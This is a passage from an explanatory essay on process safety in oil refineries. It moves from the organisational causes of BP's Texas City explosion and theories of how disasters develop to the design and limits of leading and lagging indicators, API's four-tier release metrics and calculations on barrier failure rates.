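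It is easier to show that spending fell than to show that a particular cut caused a particular accident. The link is clearest for the furnace fire of March 2004. Near the end of a turnaround, workers had found thinning pipe and left it unrepaired, and BP's investigators blamed "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". BP said it disagreed with parts of the CSB's report but, according to the Oil & Gas Journal, did not elaborate.

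### Weak engineering voices and bad news

Before merging with BP, Amoco had a central process safety group that issued engineering standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up the group and handed most of its work to individual businesses. Voluntary committees replaced it, and nobody updated Amoco's engineering specifications, though its former refineries kept using them. The Baker Panel described the result as "a number of weak process safety voices".

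At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes a year, or six to eight every working day, along with hazard studies and audits. The refinery's rules also required safety reviews of changes in staffing and organisation, but the CSB found that nobody had done these reviews for the budget cuts and reorganisations. OSHA did not require reviews of organisational change, and a 2002 survey found that only 44 per cent of American chemical companies included such changes in their review procedures.

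A similar loss of authority preceded the fire that destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that years of reorganisation and a drive to cut costs by 20 per cent had weakened the authority of the people responsible for keeping military aircraft safe to fly.

Senior managers may also never hear the warnings. BP's policy required the head of each business to send a yearly safety report to the chief executive. In practice, the staff of the vice president for refining combined the refineries' reports, and the refining and marketing division then combined the result with others. The final version omitted the deaths at Texas City in 2004. After the accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery, BP engineers reported that cost pressure had discouraged people there from raising questions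 until "eventually staff stopped asking".

But silence explains only part of the failure at Texas City, because much of the bad news did reach BP's senior managers. Executives in London saw the 2002 study. In October 2004 the head of the refinery showed senior executives photographs of the workers who had died. In February 2005 two BP vice presidents heard about the Telos survey, the unfinished safety actions and the effects of the budget cuts.

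Managers also responded badly to the three major accidents in 2004. Two of the accidents involved the process, but managers blamed them mainly on workers taking risks and breaking rules. They responded with a discipline programme, although the head of the refinery said that the workers in one of the fatal accidents had followed established procedures.

### Alarms, workarounds and paper audits

At Texas City, operators repeatedly filled the tower above the level in the written procedure during start-ups. These start-ups ended well, and the higher level became normal practice. The high-level alarm must have sounded at most start-ups, so it was no longer a sign of anything unusual.

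Alarms can also fail when there are too many of them. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) reports that US inspectors who visited refineries from 2007 on still found units where operators had to deal with an unrealistic number of alarms at once. At one site, operators had to crawl across a rack of pipes to reach a bypass valve, which gave them a good reason to look for another way of working.

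The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called the gradual acceptance of such departures the normalisation of deviance. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they did the same, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

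The shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of low risk than they seemed. Some NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. There had been 24 safe flights before the accident. The chance of 24 safe flights was nearly 100 per cent if the managers were right and 79 per cent (0.99 to the power of 24) if the engineers were right, so the record gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

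Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The same explanation, that people worked to a relaxed standard everyone thought was safe, fits the overfilled tower at Texas City. It does not fit the supervisor there who falsified a record by initialling alarm checks that nobody had finished.

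Audits should catch both kinds of departure, but auditors often check only whether the paperwork exists. Telos warned of a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, and the CSB later found several examples. Staff had marked the study of where to put the trailers as complete without any real analysis of the hazard. They had also certified an outdated start-up procedure as current and dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible. A few months before the Longford explosion, a team from Esso's parent company gave the plant's safety management system a favourable assessment, although Esso had never carried out the hazard study it had planned.

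The Nimrod had a "safety case", a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe to fly. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the key dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared much of it, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but treated the task as finished.

In 2003 a BP audit found the equipment at Texas City in poor condition and urged managers to stop tolerating overdue inspections and safety actions. The following year BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 such audits from across the company and found weak leadership and accountability in 28 businesses. BP responded by telling managers to enforce its "Golden Rules", which mostly covered personal safety, such as working at height and lifting loads.

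### Theories of how disasters develop

Several researchers have tried to explain why organisations fail to use information that could prevent a disaster. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people. He found rigid beliefs about where danger lay, complaints from outsiders that officials had dismissed, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one.

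Turner later used the term "incubation period" for the years in which such errors build up. His theory predicts that before a disaster, events will contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards, and that outsiders or junior staff will often have noticed them. The essay *Disaster Incubation* points out that people may know about these events but neglect them, or feel that nothing can be done. At Texas City the injury rate worked much like one of Turner's decoys, because managers who spent their time reducing it believed they were dealing with safety.

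The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with the process, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident. At Texas City the shut valve was an active failure, and the open stack and badly placed trailers were latent conditions. If Reason is right, replacing the operators will not help much, because the next crew will face the same conditions. The tower had been overfilled before, which supports his view.

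Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why such conditions tend to get worse. He imagined an organisation moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both tend to push the organisation towards accidents. A plant with several safety barriers can lose one without any visible effect, so nothing pushes the organisation back.

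In Rasmussen's theory, an organisation can drift towards disaster without anyone being reckless. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises his view that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares their work with the rules will always find "errors". The theory also predicts that a campaign for stricter obedience will fade as long as the pressure on costs and workload remains. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that his assumptions are consistent with one another but is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

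### Can good organisation prevent major accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal". In a complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow counted nuclear power stations and chemical plants among such systems. The Baker Panel, by contrast, opened its report with the sentence "Process safety accidents can be prevented."

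Perrow thought the usual remedies could make things worse, because adding an alarm or a backup valve makes a plant more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He advised simplifying such systems, adding slack to them, or giving up the most dangerous ones.

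Researchers at Berkeley took the opposite view in the 1980s after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all ran dangerous, complicated operations with few accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations". Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote that staff in such organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

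This research is weak because it started with organisations that had good records. Others may have the same habits and still have accidents, and some of the organisations studied may just have been lucky. A navy also doesn't have to make a profit. Organisations can also easily adopt the vocabulary without the habits. BP surveyed its staff using high-reliability ideas in 2004, and Texas City's managers used the same ideas to analyse the furnace fire. In August that year, seven months before the explosion, the site's process safety manager lectured plant managers on the importance of "preoccupation with failure".

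In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan (1993) tested both theories on the American nuclear weapons system, which looked like a success for the high-reliability school because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. In the archives he found a series of close calls, some of which safety devices had helped to cause. He had expected high-reliability theory to fit the evidence better, but concluded that Perrow's theory did. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear detonation.

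Frederick Wolf (2001) studied 36 American refineries and found that the more complex ones had more hazardous releases, as Perrow would expect. BP's managers described Texas City as twice as complex as any other refinery in the world. However, complex refineries also have more pipes and valves that can leak, so a higher number of releases does not prove that unforeseeable combinations of failures caused them.

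Texas City only partly fits Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". The displayed level fell while the tower filled, which is the kind of misleading interaction he described. But the tower had overfilled many times before, and either an automatic trip or a working level gauge could have prevented the disaster. Perrow thought that most accidents, including the loss of the Challenger, came from ordinary failures and poor management and were not normal accidents. The two schools may therefore disagree about only a small share of disasters.

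The American submarine fleet offers some of the best evidence that organisation can greatly reduce the risk of a major accident. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies everything that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface. Its inspectors do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. In the next 40 years the Navy lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion, which was not certified, compared with the 13 or so it would have lost at the old rate.

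Chance can't explain a difference that large. Better designs explain some of it, because many of the earlier losses were of primitive boats. SUBSAFE also has a narrower purpose than preventing every accident at a refinery. Still, its record suggests that an organisation can resist the drift for decades if it gives engineers authority that nobody can override for budget reasons. Perrow doubts more generally that companies under commercial pressure will do this for long. That doubt is harder to answer, and BP's record after Grangemouth supports it.

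### The problem of hindsight

Researchers arrived at these explanations mostly by studying disasters, so the explanations share a weakness with the accident cases. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than others did, and believed they would have expected it without being told. Investigators who know that a refinery exploded can make the same error when they read its old audits.

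Many refineries with similar problems have not exploded. In a United Steelworkers union survey described by Johnson, 90 per cent of 51 refineries reported at least one hazardous condition like those at Texas City, such as open vents or trailers close to process units. In the first year of a national inspection programme, OSHA issued 348 citations at 14 refineries, an average of 25 each. Inspectors often found that refineries had left safety recommendations unresolved for more than five years.

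A condition that common is almost useless as a warning. If 90 per cent of refineries have it, then even if every disaster happens at a refinery with the condition, the average risk at those refineries is only 1.11 times the overall average (1 ÷ 0.9). The true share may be lower, because the union had an interest in finding problems and not every refinery replied. Even if it were 50 per cent, the risk would be at most twice the average.

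People in the industry also thought the problems were widespread. Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Of the 331 respondents who had read at least some of the Baker Panel's report, 62.5 per cent thought about three-quarters or all of its findings applied to other plants. Only 384 of the 5,106 subscribers responded, probably those who cared most about the subject.

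One reply is that a cause need not be a good predictor. Most drivers who text at the wheel arrive safely, but texting still causes crashes. Deferred maintenance could likewise be a cause of most refinery explosions even if most refineries that defer maintenance never explode. This is a fair defence of the explanations, but it doesn't help a director who wants to know which plant is in danger.

Another reply is that Texas City stood out before the explosion. In 2004 its mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment was fit to run, ranked last among 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast and 79th of 82 in the country. If the decade's worst refinery disaster had struck one of the 82 at random, the chance of it hitting one of the bottom four would have been about 5 per cent. The low ranking is suggestive, but the investigators could choose from many rankings after the explosion. The three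 refineries that ranked lower had no accident as deadly in the next five years.

The predictions people wrote down beforehand vary in value. OSHA's records show 10 deaths at the refinery in the previous 20 years. If deaths came one at a time at that average rate, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would be 53 per cent. The 2005 forecast of a death within 12 to 18 months therefore required little more than knowledge of the site's history. The health and safety manager's email about "something bigger" was bolder, because nothing on that scale had happened there in decades.

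The best answer to the hindsight objection would be to assess many organisations and then see which ones had accidents. A few studies come close to this, including the two surveys by Payne and her colleagues, which gave mixed results. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared safety culture survey scores from nearly all American nuclear power plants with the plants' performance. Plants with better scores did better on several measures in the same year, but the evidence that they also did better later was more tentative, and none of the plants had a major accident.

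A study of actual disasters would take far too long to show whether drift makes them more likely. Suppose half of all refineries have drifted and this triples their risk of a major accident, from one in 1,000 a year to three in 1,000. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 26 major accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 150 or so refineries in the United States would take about 87 years to have that many. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to study more frequent events, such as releases and barrier failures.

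## Indicators built on releases and barriers

Releases and barrier failures come from the process itself, and at many plants they happen often enough to count. Companies and regulators have argued since the Texas City explosion about which of them to count, and much of the argument has been over whether an indicator is "leading" or "lagging". The terms come from economics, where a leading indicator changes direction before the economy does. In safety, a lagging indicator usually counts unwanted events that have already happened, while a leading indicator usually measures the state of the barriers, or the work that maintains them, before an accident.

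### Personal or process, leading or lagging

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins points out that these words have nothing to do with the difference between personal and process safety. He combines the two distinctions in a two-by-two table, filled in here with examples.

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Share of scaffold inspections done on time | Recordable injury rate |
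| Process safety | Share of relief valve tests done on time | Number of fires and releases |

The Baker Panel confused the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between personal and process safety. It blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators instead of leading ones. But BP was relying on its injury rate, and Hopkins says the problem with that rate was that it measured personal safety. A leading indicator of personal safety would have been no better, because whether scaffolds are inspected on time doesn't indicate the level in a column. A lagging indicator of process safety would have helped a lot, and BP already had one in its count of losses of containment, which rose by half in two years.

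The panel's advice supports Hopkins. The main new measure it recommended to BP was a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process injuries, all of which are lagging indicators. John Mogford, who led BP's internal investigation, also cared more about how often incidents occur than about whether an indicator is called leading or lagging. He wrote in 2005 that because catastrophes are rare, companies should prefer leading indicators "or at least lagging indicators of relevant, more frequent incidents".

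### Three measures of one alarm

Hopkins finds it more useful to sort process indicators into three types, which he calls A, B and C. For the high-level alarm on a distillation column, they would be:

- Type A, safety work done: the share of scheduled alarm tests that technicians did on time.
- Type B, failures found in tests: the share of those tests in which the alarm did not sound.
- Type C, failures met in use: the number of times liquid rose past the alarm point and the alarm stayed silent.

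A plant can do well on one type and badly on another. Its type A figure is poor if its technicians are months behind on testing, even if every alarm works. If they test every alarm on schedule and find that a fifth don't work, the type A figure is perfect but the type B figure is poor. At Texas City a supervisor initialled alarm checks that nobody had finished, so a type A figure based on the paperwork would have looked fine. The type C evidence came the night before the explosion, when the backup alarm did not sound as the tower filled.

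The Baker Panel's report never settles which of these types are leading. In one place it describes lagging indicators as measures of harm, such as injuries and damage, but elsewhere its examples of them include leaks and failed alarms, which may harm nobody. It links leading indicators to planned testing and inspection, but its examples are all of type A, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. It does not mention inspection results.

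The British regulator's 2006 guide, *Developing Process Safety Indicators*, usually known as HSG254, has a similar problem. Hopkins found that it draws the distinction in three different ways.

| Type | By the guide's definition | By most of its examples | By its contrast of inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety work done | Neither | Leading | Leading |
| B: failures found in tests | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
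| C: failures met in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins asks whether the events happen often enough to form a rate, rather than trying to repair the definitions. Deaths may be frequent enough for an industry but not for one site, which is the "zoom effect" again. He would start with type C, because each failure in use brings the plant a step closer to an accident, and move back towards tests and maintenance work only as far as needed to find events frequent enough to form a rate. If a mining industry with thousands of deaths a year doubled its safety audits and the deaths continued, the extra audits would not show that the mines had become safer.

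Preferring frequent events is a good rule for choosing among equally relevant measures, but it can mislead if managers treat frequency as sufficient. Injuries are frequent too, so the rule works only after someone has restricted the list to events that can lead to a major accident.

### The debate in Safety Science

The journal *Safety Science* published Hopkins's article in 2009 with more than 20 contributions from researchers and practitioners. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, sorts the replies into two groups. Urban Kjellén, Johnny Dyreborg and Patrick Hudson wanted to keep the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. David Woods and John Wreathall thought it distracted from more important questions, and Gerard Zwetsloot was more interested in whether indicators help an organisation to learn.

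Hopkins answered that people were using "leading" and "lagging" in two incompatible senses. In the first, which HSG254 follows, the terms are relative to a particular barrier, so a failed alarm is a lagging indicator of the alarm system even if nothing leaks. In the second, an indicator is leading if it measures what happens before a loss of containment and lagging if it measures what happens after, so the same failed alarm is a leading indicator. Mazri adds a third sense, found in Kjellén's reply and elsewhere, in which an indicator is leading if it picks up changes in the organisation that will later raise or lower the risk.

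Because of this disagreement, two companies may both tell their boards that half their indicators are leading, when one means finished training courses and the other means failed shutdown valves. Those who defended the distinction were reasonably concerned that a board that counts only leaks will learn about a decaying barrier only after it has failed. Naming the type of indicator, such as "failures found in tests", addresses that concern and avoids the confusion because the name has only one meaning.

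### The method in HSG254

Whatever the faults of its vocabulary, HSG254 gives companies a procedure for choosing indicators. It has six steps, shown here for the overfilled column.

1. Senior managers appoint someone to lead the work and a small team that includes people who run and maintain the plant.
2. The team decides what to cover, such as one unit or a whole site, and lists what could go wrong there. For the column, liquid could fill the vessel and escape through the relief valves.
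3. For each scenario, the team lists the "risk control systems" that should prevent it, such as instruments and alarms, start-up procedures, training and maintenance. It writes down what each system should achieve and picks a lagging indicator of whether it does. For the instruments, that might be the number of times the level goes above its safe limit.
4. The team works out which parts of each system must not fail and sets a leading indicator for each, with a tolerance. It might track the share of level gauges that pass their tests, and require managers to act if the share falls below 98 per cent.
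5. Staff collect the figures and report them so that managers can see the leading and lagging indicators for each system together.
6. Managers review the results, and also review whether the indicators and tolerances are still the right ones.

The pairing in steps 3 and 4 is the most useful part, because a mismatch between the two figures helps narrow down the cause of a problem. If every gauge passes its test but the level keeps exceeding its limit, either the tests are poor or the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the start-up procedure. At Texas City the level went above the transmitter's range in most start-ups, so the lagging indicator in this example would have shown a problem for years, regardless of the test results.

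Mazri considers this the most workable link between leading and lagging indicators, because testing gauges affects their reliability fairly directly. Its effect on the number of explosions is much less direct, and too many other things affect that number. The drawback is that the method treats each system separately, so nobody adds up the declines if a cut in the maintenance budget weakens the gauges, alarms and valves at once. Each pair of indicators may show only a small decline that is within its tolerance.

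Companies found such guidance hard to apply. In 2011 British explosives manufacturers, the Ministry of Defence and the regulator formed a group to pool the indicators they used. Threlfall and Bridgewater, in *A database of Safety Performance Indicators for the Explosives Industry*, report that the group collected 135 indicators and kept 80 for general use. Members could easily count attendance at training courses but struggled to measure competence. Outside auditors had difficulty checking the figures. The group also came to distrust indicators that always gave good results, and suggested replacing them.

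### API's four tiers

American oil companies adopted a standard that applies the same definitions to every site. The American Petroleum Institute, or API, first published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, after the CSB had called for such a standard in its report on Texas City. API (2026) announced the fourth edition on 6 August 2026. The standard sorts events and measures into four tiers:

- Tier 1: the most serious losses of containment.
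- Tier 2: smaller losses of containment that still exceed a set limit.
- Tier 3: challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that opens or a process that goes outside its safe limits.
- Tier 4: the state of the management system, such as overdue inspections and unfinished safety actions.

CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) gives the detailed criteria from the standard's 2016 second edition. A release counts as Tier 1 if it kills a worker or keeps one off work, puts an outsider in hospital, leads officials to evacuate the neighbourhood or tell people to stay indoors, or causes a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000. It also counts if the amount of material released within one hour reaches a set threshold, even if nobody is hurt and nothing burns.

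| Material released outdoors within one hour | Tier 1 from | Tier 2 from |
|---|---|---|
| The most toxic gases | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| Petrol and similar liquids | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |

The fourth edition adjusts the cost limits for inflation and refines how companies judge the hazard of a release that doesn't ignite.

These criteria fix the main defect of the injury rate, which does not count releases that hurt nobody. But fixed limits produce some odd results. In one of CCPS's examples, ten barrels of petrol leak from a pipe within an hour, which is Tier 1. In another, the same amount leaks over two weeks and is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. This classification makes sense as a judgement about vapour cloud size, but a leak that goes unnoticed for two weeks may indicate poorer inspection.

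The rate uses the same arithmetic as the injury rate:

Tier 1 rate = (number of Tier 1 events × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

Hours worked are a poor measure of exposure to process hazards, which depend more on how much material the plant handles and how often it starts up and shuts down. A refinery that brings in 2,000 contractors to overhaul a unit adds many hours, so its Tier 1 rate falls even if the number of releases stays the same. Across American refineries in 2021, according to AFPM, Tier 1 events rose by 13 per cent, from 85 to 96, but the rate rose by 25 per cent because hours fell by 10 per cent.

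A simple count also gives a spill just over the limit the same weight as an explosion. Companies therefore score each Tier 1 event on harm to people, damage from fire or explosion, amount released, effects on the community and environmental harm. Each category can add 1, 3, 9 or 27 points. A fire that kills one contractor (9 points), costs $2 million (3) and follows a release of four times the Tier 1 limit (3) would score 15 points. The severity rate uses the same formula, with total points in place of the number of events.

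The points help to separate moderate accidents from trivial ones, but they don't show how much worse a catastrophe is, because the scores are capped. An accident that kills two people scores 27 points in the first category, the same as one that kills 2,000. No event can score more than 135 points in total, so nine fires like the one in the example would together score as much as the worst possible chemical disaster.

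Below Tier 2, companies choose their own measures. In CCPS's 2013 *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, 41 of 43 companies used such measures, with between three and 28 each. They favoured following up on audit findings and hazard studies, reporting near misses, and reporting the figures to senior managers. The survey describes the industry as still "experimenting and discovering" which measures were worth having. The companies were rating their own measures, with no comparison against later accidents.

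### The public record to 2026

Each year API collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events at American refineries. The 2025 results cover 92 refineries with 94 per cent of the country's refining capacity. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 165 | 0.123 | 359 | 0.268 |
| 2012 | 106 | 0.075 | 315 | 0.223 |
| 2015 | 147 | 0.095 | 290 | 0.188 |
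| 2016 | 84 | 0.055 | 260 | 0.170 |
| 2020 | 85 | 0.061 | 182 | 0.131 |
| 2021 | 96 | 0.077 | 219 | 0.176 |
| 2023 | 85 | 0.060 | 211 | 0.150 |
| 2024 | 90 | 0.065 | 234 | 0.170 |
| 2025 | 77 | 0.057 | 182 | 0.136 |

(API's own table gives 0.2861 as the Tier 2 rate for 2011, but two digits are the wrong way round. The number of events implies 0.268, which matches API's chart.)

Tier 1 and Tier 2 events both fell in 2025, but API warns against comparing one year with the next. Chance alone could easily produce the Tier 1 fall, from 90 to 77. The Tier 2 fall is larger than chance would usually produce, but one or two changes that large would not be surprising among 14 such comparisons. API prefers five-year averages, which it says have levelled off. The Tier 1 average reached its lowest point, 0.061, in 2020 and was 0.066 in 2025.

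The industry's claims of improvement depend heavily on the starting year. AFPM's *Health & Safety* reports that Tier 1 rates fell by half over a decade. In AFPM's figures, the refining rate fell by 56 per cent between 2011 and 2022, but it fell by more than a third in the first year. Measured from 2012, the fall is 31 per cent. Companies first applied the definitions in 2011, so part of the early drop may reflect their learning how to classify releases.

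Changes in the standard also make it harder to compare years. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) covers the second edition, which raised the damage limit for a Tier 1 fire from $25,000 to $100,000 in 2016. Tier 1 events fell from 147 to 84 that year. Moving fires from Tier 1 to Tier 2 can't fully explain the drop, because Tier 2 would have grown by about 60 events, but it shrank by 30. Either other things improved as well, or 2015 was an unusually bad year. The new cost limits in the 2026 edition will create a similar break in the data.

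API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use because Tier 3 and 4 indicators differ from one facility to another. Those differences are a fair reason not to rank refineries by these indicators. But keeping them internal means that a neighbour or an investor learns how many releases happened across the industry, but not whether the shutdown valves at a particular refinery pass their tests.

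The CSB accepted this standard with some reluctance. The board had recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union write it together, with government, environmental groups and scientists on the committee. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) records that the third edition contained the indicators the board wanted and made the severity points compulsory, but that the drafting committee included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. In October 2022, more than 15 years after making the recommendation, the board closed it as an "acceptable alternative action".

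The CSB's future is uncertain. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, and the White House has proposed ending its funding, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* describes a House proposal to cut the budget to about $8.2 million. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had since approved $14 million for 2027, but that both chambers and the president still had to agree. The board was still working in July, when it closed a recommendation to API about valves that let operators isolate equipment remotely, according to CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2026 52* (2026).

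The CSB's work matters for indicators partly because the industry's figures cover so few workplaces. For example, API's refinery survey will not include the tank failure that killed 11 people at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026. The CSB has also criticised the government's plan to loosen the risk management rules, under which plants file the accident histories that Elliott and colleagues compared with injury rates.

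### How Norway weights precursors

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, combines different kinds of precursor into one number. Jan Erik Vinnem, Terje Aven and colleagues described the method in *Major hazard risk indicators for monitoring of trends in the Norwegian offshore petroleum sector* (2006). Companies report gas leaks, losses of well control, ships on a collision course, structural damage and other events that could destroy a platform. Analysts give each kind of event a weight, which is the number of deaths they would expect on average from an event of that kind. They estimate it from risk models that take account of, for example, the size of a leak and the type of platform. The indicator is then

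R = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …) ÷ activity

where n is the number of events of each kind, w is its weight, and activity is usually hours worked.

Suppose the platforms have ten small leaks one year, each with a weight of 0.002. The total is 0.02 expected deaths. The next year they have five small leaks and one large one with a weight of 0.05. The number of leaks has fallen from ten to six, but the weighted total has tripled to 0.06. (These weights are invented.)

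API's severity points mostly reflect the actual consequences of a release, whereas Norway's weights reflect the potential ones. Norway also counts gas leaks by flow rate, with a threshold of 0.1 kg a second, while API's thresholds use the mass released. If a crew stops a leak just above Norway's threshold after two minutes, about 12 kg escapes, which is below API's Tier 2 limit of 50 kg. The fast response deserves credit, but the pipe still failed, and more gas could escape next time if the crew takes longer.

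The method's weakness is its weights. Major accidents are too rare to check them against, so any error in the risk models carries over into the indicator. One heavily weighted event can also dominate a year's total, so the regulator averages the total over three years.

Norwegian operators also report how many tests they ran on gas detectors, emergency valves and other barriers, and how many failed. These are type B figures, and the regulator publishes them for the industry. This reporting shows that companies can share barrier test results externally, at least for equipment that is similar across platforms.

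### Two barriers and a hidden 36-fold increase

A calculation shows why barrier tests matter so much. Suppose something happens at a plant every two years that would cause a major accident if nothing stopped it, such as a column starting to overfill. Two independent barriers stand in the way, an alarm that prompts an operator to act and an automatic trip. Each fails 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of major accidents a year is

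0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 years. Technicians then carry out spot tests and find that each barrier now fails 6 per cent of the time. The expected number becomes

0.5 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0018

or one in about 556 years. Each barrier is six times less reliable, and the risk is 36 times greater. Meanwhile people trip on kerbs and cut their hands as often as before, so the injury rate stays the same.

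Such a decline can happen without anyone damaging the equipment. Suppose an alarm of this kind breaks once in 50 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a broken alarm stays broken for about six months on average, so the alarm is out of order 1 per cent of the time. If a manager saves money by testing every six years, a broken alarm stays broken for about three years, and the alarm is out of order 6 per cent of the time. A type A measure would reveal the change at once if it compared the tests with the original schedule rather than the new one.

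Failures in use would be too rare to show much here. The alarm is needed only once every two years, so it would fail in use once in 200 years before the decline and once in 33 years after it. By Hopkins's own rule, managers have to move back to tests. A site with 50 such alarms that tests each one twice a year has 100 results a year, and should expect one failure at a failure rate of 1 per cent and six at 6 per cent. If managers investigate whenever four or more tests fail in a year, they will catch the decline 86 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in about one year in 50. Detecting even a doubling of process-related injuries from a total injury count would take many thousands of injuries.

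The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both barriers, such as a loss of power or a technician who miscalibrates both level sensors.

| Each barrier fails | Accidents a year if independent | Accidents a year if one failure in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000 years) | 0.00054 (1 in 1,850 years) |
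| 6% of the time | 0.0018 (1 in 556 years) | 0.0045 (1 in 224 years) |

With shared causes included, the risk is about 11 times what the simple calculation gives for the well-maintained plant, and 2.5 times for the neglected one. Nearly all the risk at the well-maintained plant comes from shared failures, because two separate failures rarely coincide there.

Test results reveal little about these shared causes. At the well-maintained plant, both barriers would be down together only one time in 1,000, and technicians who test the alarm in March and the trip in June would miss even those joint failures. Engineers have to check directly whether the barriers share a sensor, a power supply, a contractor or a maintenance budget.

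### Do the lower tiers foretell the higher ones?

API and CCPS arrange the four tiers as a triangle, with many small events at the bottom and a few serious ones at the top. This triangle is better than Heinrich's because small and serious events can have the same cause. For example, the same corroded pipe can leak 60 kg of gas or 600 kg. CCPS therefore treats Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events.

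Evidence for this is thin. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, found little published empirical research on process safety indicators and no demonstrated link between leading and lagging ones. They concluded that most published indicators are not "solid" enough. Mazri likewise says that nobody has shown a steady relationship between the tiers. Neither review shows that the relationship is absent. (Surveys of safety climate, another candidate for a leading indicator, have so far been weak predictors too.)

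In a rough test using API's figures, the Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates moved in the same direction in nine of the 14 years from 2012 to 2025. The correlation between their yearly changes is 0.55, just above the 0.53 needed for statistical significance, but it drops to 0.39 without the first year. Both rates are also divided by the same hours worked, so a change in hours moves them in the same direction even if the number of releases doesn't change.

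A leading indicator should also change before the outcome it is meant to predict. The Tier 1 rate moved in the same direction as the previous year's change in the Tier 2 rate in only four of 13 cases. This is weak evidence against the triangle, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which makes successive changes go in opposite directions. But nobody could have used the national figures to forecast the next year's serious releases.

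National totals are the wrong data for this question. It would be better to compare individual refineries and see whether those with more Tier 2 events go on to have more Tier 1 events. If the half with more Tier 2 events had twice the Tier 1 rate of the other half, researchers would need only about 70 Tier 1 events to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. American refineries reported 77 in 2025 alone. Researchers would want a few more years of data to allow for differences in size and complexity, but they could answer the question soon if companies released figures for each site. API's tables give only industry totals.

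Even a clear answer would be about Tier 1 events, most of which hurt nobody. Whether one of them leads to an explosion that kills 15 people depends on ignition, on where people are standing and on barriers that a leak count doesn't measure.

### Few events, and ways to distort them

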